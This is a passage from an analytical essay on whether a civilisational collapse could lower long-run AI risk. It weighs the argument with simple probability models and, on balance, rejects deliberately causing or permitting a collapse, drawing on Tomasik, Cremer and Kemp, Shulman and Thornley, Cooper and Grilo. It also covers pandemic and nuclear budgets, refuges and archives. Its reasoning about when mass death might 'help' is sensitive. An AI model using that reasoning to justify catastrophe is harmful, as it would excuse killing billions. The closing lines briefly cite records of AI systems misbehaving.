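The right not to be killed also rules out causing a collapse more clearly than it rules out failing to prevent one. But people have duties to rescue others when they easily can, and some people have taken on stronger duties. A health minister who let a pandemic spread because she hoped the survivors' descendants would be wiser would betray the people she had promised to protect.

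The risk of extinction is a second reason, but it carries little weight with the people most tempted by the argument, who are extremely pessimistic about the present.

It becomes more persuasive because nobody could choose how bad a disaster would be. Suppose p1 is 50 per cent, and half of all disasters would stop short of a collapse and only frighten governments into a more reckless AI race, raising p1 to 60 per cent. With x at 5 per cent, p2 would then have to be below about 37 per cent, instead of 47 per cent, for a disaster to lower the risk on average. An extreme pessimist about the present could still think a successor civilisation would meet this much stricter condition.

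If nobody knows whether a collapse would help or harm the long-run future, uncertainty about p2 alone gives no clear reason to prevent one or to let it happen. But the deaths are certain, so a collapse would do enormous harm now for the sake of a long-run benefit that might not come, and the long-run effect might even be a further harm.

Any estimate that favours a collapse also deserves distrust, because such estimates are subject to a "winner's curse". Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes this problem among AI developers, where those who most underestimate the dangers of a system are the most likely to release it. Suppose a collapse would really raise the total risk by 10 percentage points, and 100 people independently estimate the effect, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the most favourable estimate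 will show a collapse lowering the risk by about 15 points. The person who made it will probably find it convincing, and is the most likely of the 100 to act on it.

Tomasik's argument in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay is meant to apply even to people who accept the conclusion and are right. He says they should never support catastrophes, and should probably oppose them when doing so takes very little, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them. Supporting something that nearly everyone else regards as a horror would be an inefficient way to achieve anything and a bad way to live in a society. They should instead look for "win-win" changes that improve the future without attacking what others value.

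His own ethics make this argument unusually hard to sustain. A pure negative utilitarian thinks that only reducing suffering matters, so the loss of future lives is not bad in itself. Such a person may not count extinction as a loss or accept rights that hold regardless of outcomes. The argument then depends mostly on the reasons for cooperating with everyone else.

Tomasik's appeal to efficiency works well for anyone who expects to need other people's trust, which includes every movement, charity and government. It is weaker against somebody who plans to act once, in secret, and doesn't care about their reputation. His appeal to reasonable rules for getting along with others is better protection against that person, because a long chain of speculative reasoning that ends in billions of deaths is much more likely to contain a mistake than to justify an exception. This reason partly repeats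 the argument from uncertainty.

Only an absolute right not to be killed is enough on its own to rule out deliberately causing a collapse, and only for people who believe in such a right. The other reasons against it are much stronger together than separately. Anyone who wants more time before advanced AI also has to compare a collapse with other ways of gaining time, such as a negotiated slowdown, and not just with doing nothing.

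### How others might use the argument

Someone who spreads the argument might help others misuse it, even if they would never act on it themselves. Tomasik wanted people to explore the idea that a small disaster might "inoculate" the world against larger ones, but to word it so that nobody could quote it out of context.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, have a broader worry about research on existential risk. They mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that there is great value in people becoming something beyond human, that it is always better to have more happy lives, and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. They quote a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist. On those figures, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth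 of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives.

They think that few ordinary groups of citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of such a future, but that the techno-utopian approach could recommend it. They don't claim that most people who hold these beliefs want this sacrifice, and they compare them to Marx, who never meant communism to justify a dictatorship.

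Cremer and Kemp's examples come mostly from governments. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, with its sweeping security powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led it to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. They object to two of Bostrom's proposals. One is constant surveillance, in which everyone might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. The other is that a country might sometimes be justified in striking first at another that was developing technology that could end life on Earth.

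A government could easily misuse the case for a successor civilisation in the same way. The leaders who start the war in OscarD's scenario, for example, could tell themselves that the survivors' descendants would handle AI better than the rival that was winning the race. They wouldn't have to find this very convincing if it excused something they already wanted to do.

However, most of this evidence shows that frightened governments grab power, not that caring about the far future makes them worse. Governments did this long before anyone wrote about existential risk. Beckstead was willing to grant that the far future outweighs everything else, and used this as a reason to prevent more kinds of catastrophe. Someone who grants this would welcome a collapse only if they were also optimistic about the successor and had no respect for the rights of people alive now.

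Cremer and Kemp favour a democratic remedy, in which citizens' assemblies would discuss proposals for reducing existential risk and a wider public would approve them, since the public would bear the consequences. This would be strong protection against an open proposal to cause a collapse, because voters would expect to be killed. It would protect less against decisions made in secret or in a few minutes, and democracy did not prevent the US president from gaining the power to launch nuclear weapons.

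Shulman and Thornley, who write as longtermists (people especially concerned with how the long-run future goes), partly agree. They say the usual longtermist argument "overshoots" because, as a basis for policy, it would have governments impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in existential risk. They recommend that longtermists commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, which measures benefits by what citizens would be willing to pay for them. Their reasons are partly moral, since people should respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They also recognise that the public may fear what longtermists would do with unaccountable power.

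This is a good answer to the danger that longtermists might lobby governments for terrible policies, but neither it nor a citizens' assembly can constrain a fanatic or a general. Openness may help a little with both. In her forum post *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Cremer urged effective altruists to make their funding decisions transparent and to stop treating everything as information too dangerous to share. Dzoldzaya suspected that many people privately wonder whether collapse might be desirable. If so, they are more likely to discover what is wrong with the idea when others discuss it in public.

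### Whether to spend less on pandemics and nuclear war

A much more common decision is how to divide money between risks. Someone who thinks AI is the largest danger, and that a successor civilisation might handle it better, could conclude that preventing pandemics and nuclear wars is a waste of money.

Shulman and Thornley show why this doesn't follow. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next ten years. They list precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department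 of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of this benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, and none of it depends on p2. The weakest part is the figure of 0.1 points, which is defended only briefly, as a low bar. But someone who thinks a successor civilisation would handle advanced AI better still has this reason to prevent a collapse, unless they let the far future override the interests of everyone alive today.

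The largest risk also doesn't necessarily need the largest budget. More than half of the risk in their calculation comes from AI, yet about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in their itemised spending would go on biological defences. AI safety and governance and the prevention of nuclear war would each get up to $10 billion. A national system to detect new pathogens in rivers and waste water would cost over $10 billion a year to run, whereas the AI money would mostly pay for research. The biological defences could also be worth their cost without stopping a worldwide collapse. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion on an estimate they cite, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these defences would cost each year.

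In his GiveWell post, Beckstead called for a "dual focus" on extinction and lesser catastrophes, based only on their effects on the long-run future. He reasoned that lesser catastrophes are much more likely than extinction, except possibly in the case of AI. If each has some chance of permanently spoiling the future, the total damage from them could be roughly comparable to that from extinction.

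The table below uses estimates from the 2008 survey that Tomasik quotes. Its last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance that more than a billion people die but some survive. This is the share of the future's value that a lesser catastrophe would have to destroy, on average, to be as serious a danger as extinction.

| Catastrophe | Over a billion deaths | Extinction | Share of the future lost for a tie |
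|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

Whether lesser catastrophes reach these shares depends on what a successor would be like. If p1 is 10 per cent, p2 is 20 per cent and x is 5 per cent, a collapse reduces the future's expected value by about 16 per cent. If p1 is instead 50 per cent and p2 is 40 per cent, a collapse increases it by about 14 per cent. Most disasters that killed a billion people would not end industry everywhere, so the average effect would be smaller in either case. Beckstead's argument therefore works only for people who expect a successor to do worse, or about as well with some risk of non-recovery. People who expect a successor to do better have to appeal instead to the interests of people alive now.

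Beckstead also gave reasons that don't depend on any of this. It may be easier to win public support for preventing likelier disasters, and easier to think about what to do about them. In the comments, Shulman objected that the total danger from a risk doesn't show how much extra work on it would achieve, and that governments might be neglecting extinction risks in particular. Beckstead replied that the lesser catastrophes seemed about as neglected.

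Even if preventing catastrophes is good, Tomasik thinks the money would be better spent working directly on international cooperation, especially over AI, because that has fewer steps that could go wrong. MacAskill's Sisyphus risk instead favours saving some money for preventing disasters after advanced AI has arrived.

### Cooper's calculators and Grilo's objection

Cooper, who writes online as Arepo, has built two calculators to replace vague impressions of how bad a collapse would be. In the simpler one, civilisation is always in one of several states, such as preindustrial, industrial or the present "time of perils", and the user enters the chance of moving from each state to each of the others. The calculator then works out the chance of eventually settling other star systems. If that outcome has a value of V, and everything else is negligible by comparison, then being in state S is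 worth

V × P(settling other star systems, starting from S).

Under Cooper's early inputs, which come with a warning not to take them too seriously, the present civilisation has a 52 per cent chance, a preindustrial world has 23 per cent, and a civilisation that has recovered and reached a later time of perils has 28 per cent. Extinction would lose all 52 percentage points, while falling back to a preindustrial world would lose 29, so falling back is 56 per cent as bad as extinction.

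Most of that loss comes from assuming that a successor that has already recovered does far worse than the present civilisation, with a 28 per cent chance against 52. Falling all the way back to farming lowers the chance by only another 5 points. If the recovered successor had the same 52 per cent chance as people today, and the chance after a fall back to farming rose in proportion, a collapse would be only about 18 per cent as bad as extinction. The calculator is useful for showing how much depends on this comparison, but it can't establish which figure is right, and neither calculator models the risk from AI explicitly.

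Denkenberger, who had modelled recovery from nuclear war himself, told Cooper that he had changed his approach. He realised that a war could also damage the long-run future by making a global tyranny more likely or by leaving worse values in later AI systems. He now estimates the total loss of future value from a catastrophe, instead of modelling only whether civilisation would recover. This seems right, since failure to recover is only one of the ways a collapse could do lasting harm. But combining everything into one number makes it harder for a critic to see which part to dispute.

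Grilo thinks the subject matters much less than Cooper does, because the disasters in question are so unlikely. Grilo puts the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and the chance that a nuclear war's effects on the climate would kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 3 in a million. Shulman and Thornley, by contrast, start from a 5 per cent chance this century of a nuclear war that kills at least 5 billion people.

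Even human extinction wouldn't be final in Grilo's view, because another intelligent species might evolve. Grilo assumes an average wait of 132 million years and a billion years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so the chance that no such species appears is

e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.05 per cent.

Cooper replied that the Earth would more likely become uninhabitable to intelligent life in 100 to 500 million years. In Grilo's formula, that raises the chance of failure to between 2 and 47 per cent. Cooper added that human intelligence might have been an evolutionary accident that would never recur, and that a new species might also lack the fuel and ores to leave the planet. Tomasik is closer to Cooper's view, and guesses that there is only about a 10 per cent chance that another species would colonise space if humans died out.

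Cooper also distrusted any single figure for events we have so little experience of. Grilo replied that an average limits how much weight anyone can give to higher values, but this also shows how fragile the low estimates are. To keep an average of 3 in a million, a person can't allow even a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000, because that possibility alone would add 10 in a million to the average. Very few people should be that sure of a model of nuclear winter.

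Even if Grilo is right, the practical advice may change little, because Grilo recommends judging work on these disasters by the lives it saves per dollar, which is close to what Shulman and Thornley recommend for governments.

### Preparing for recovery

Some preparations for a collapse would mostly help people alive now. Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food if smoke or ash dims the sun, such as from seaweed or cold-tolerant crops. Shulman expects fewer people to starve after a nuclear war than Rodriguez does, partly because he thinks emergency measures like these are more likely to work. Food plans might also keep a catastrophe from becoming a collapse, so they are worthwhile on almost any view of p2.

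Shulman and Thornley describe refuges as large, well-equipped shelters in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. They call refuges a "pure longtermist good" because almost nobody alive today would get a place, so they say governments should fund them only as far as citizens want to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, that would come to $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges.

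Refuges mainly lower x, and they may not lower it much. Beckstead studied them and found relatively little potential for extra efforts to improve the odds of recovery. Shulman agreed that people already fund refuges generously for other reasons, and submarines and military bunkers might serve the same purpose. A refuge could also affect p2, because the people in it might found the next civilisation. If those people are generals and billionaires, the new civilisation may inherit their habits of government.

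Tomasik opposes most recovery measures. He argues that preventing a disaster avoids the wars and disorder that follow it, whereas shelters only help humanity last long enough to spread suffering through space. This objection rests on his view that reducing suffering is what matters, and people who think the future would contain much more good than bad can reject it. His other objection, which doesn't depend on that view, is that people who expect to recover may take bigger risks, much as a well-insured driver may take less care. This danger seems small for public food plans but more serious when a leader with a comfortable bunker is deciding whether to risk a war. Tomasik makes an exception for measures that also keep society stable after lesser disasters, so he might accept the food plans.

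Archives would be much cheaper than refuges. Because digital storage decays, MacAskill suggests putting the main findings of alignment research on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and keeping copies in several places. He also thought a reader's suggestion to print a collection of AI safety papers was sensible, since it would cost so little. Acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries in decent conditions, and people could read them with simple tools. The code-hosting company GitHub has already stored copies of its users' code in the Arctic on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years.

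One participant in that discussion doubted that archives would make much difference. Books are already cheap and plentiful, and it was hard to imagine a civilisation failing because it lacked some insight that people have today. That may well be true, but an archive doesn't have to make much difference to be worth its price. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a collapse before advanced AI followed by a recovery, an even chance that the successor finds the archive in time, and a reduction in p2 of half a percentage point if it does. The archive then lowers the overall risk of AI catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's precautions cost $4 billion for each thousandth of a point. At that price the archive would be worth $20 billion, or still $20 million if the estimate were a thousand times too high. (These numbers are invented, and a government that counted only benefits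 to living people would pay much less.)

An archive should leave out instructions for training powerful models where it can, to avoid widening the gap between the successor's ability to build AI and its ability to align it. The archive could include records of how AI systems have misbehaved, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and of which agreements between rivals held and which failed.
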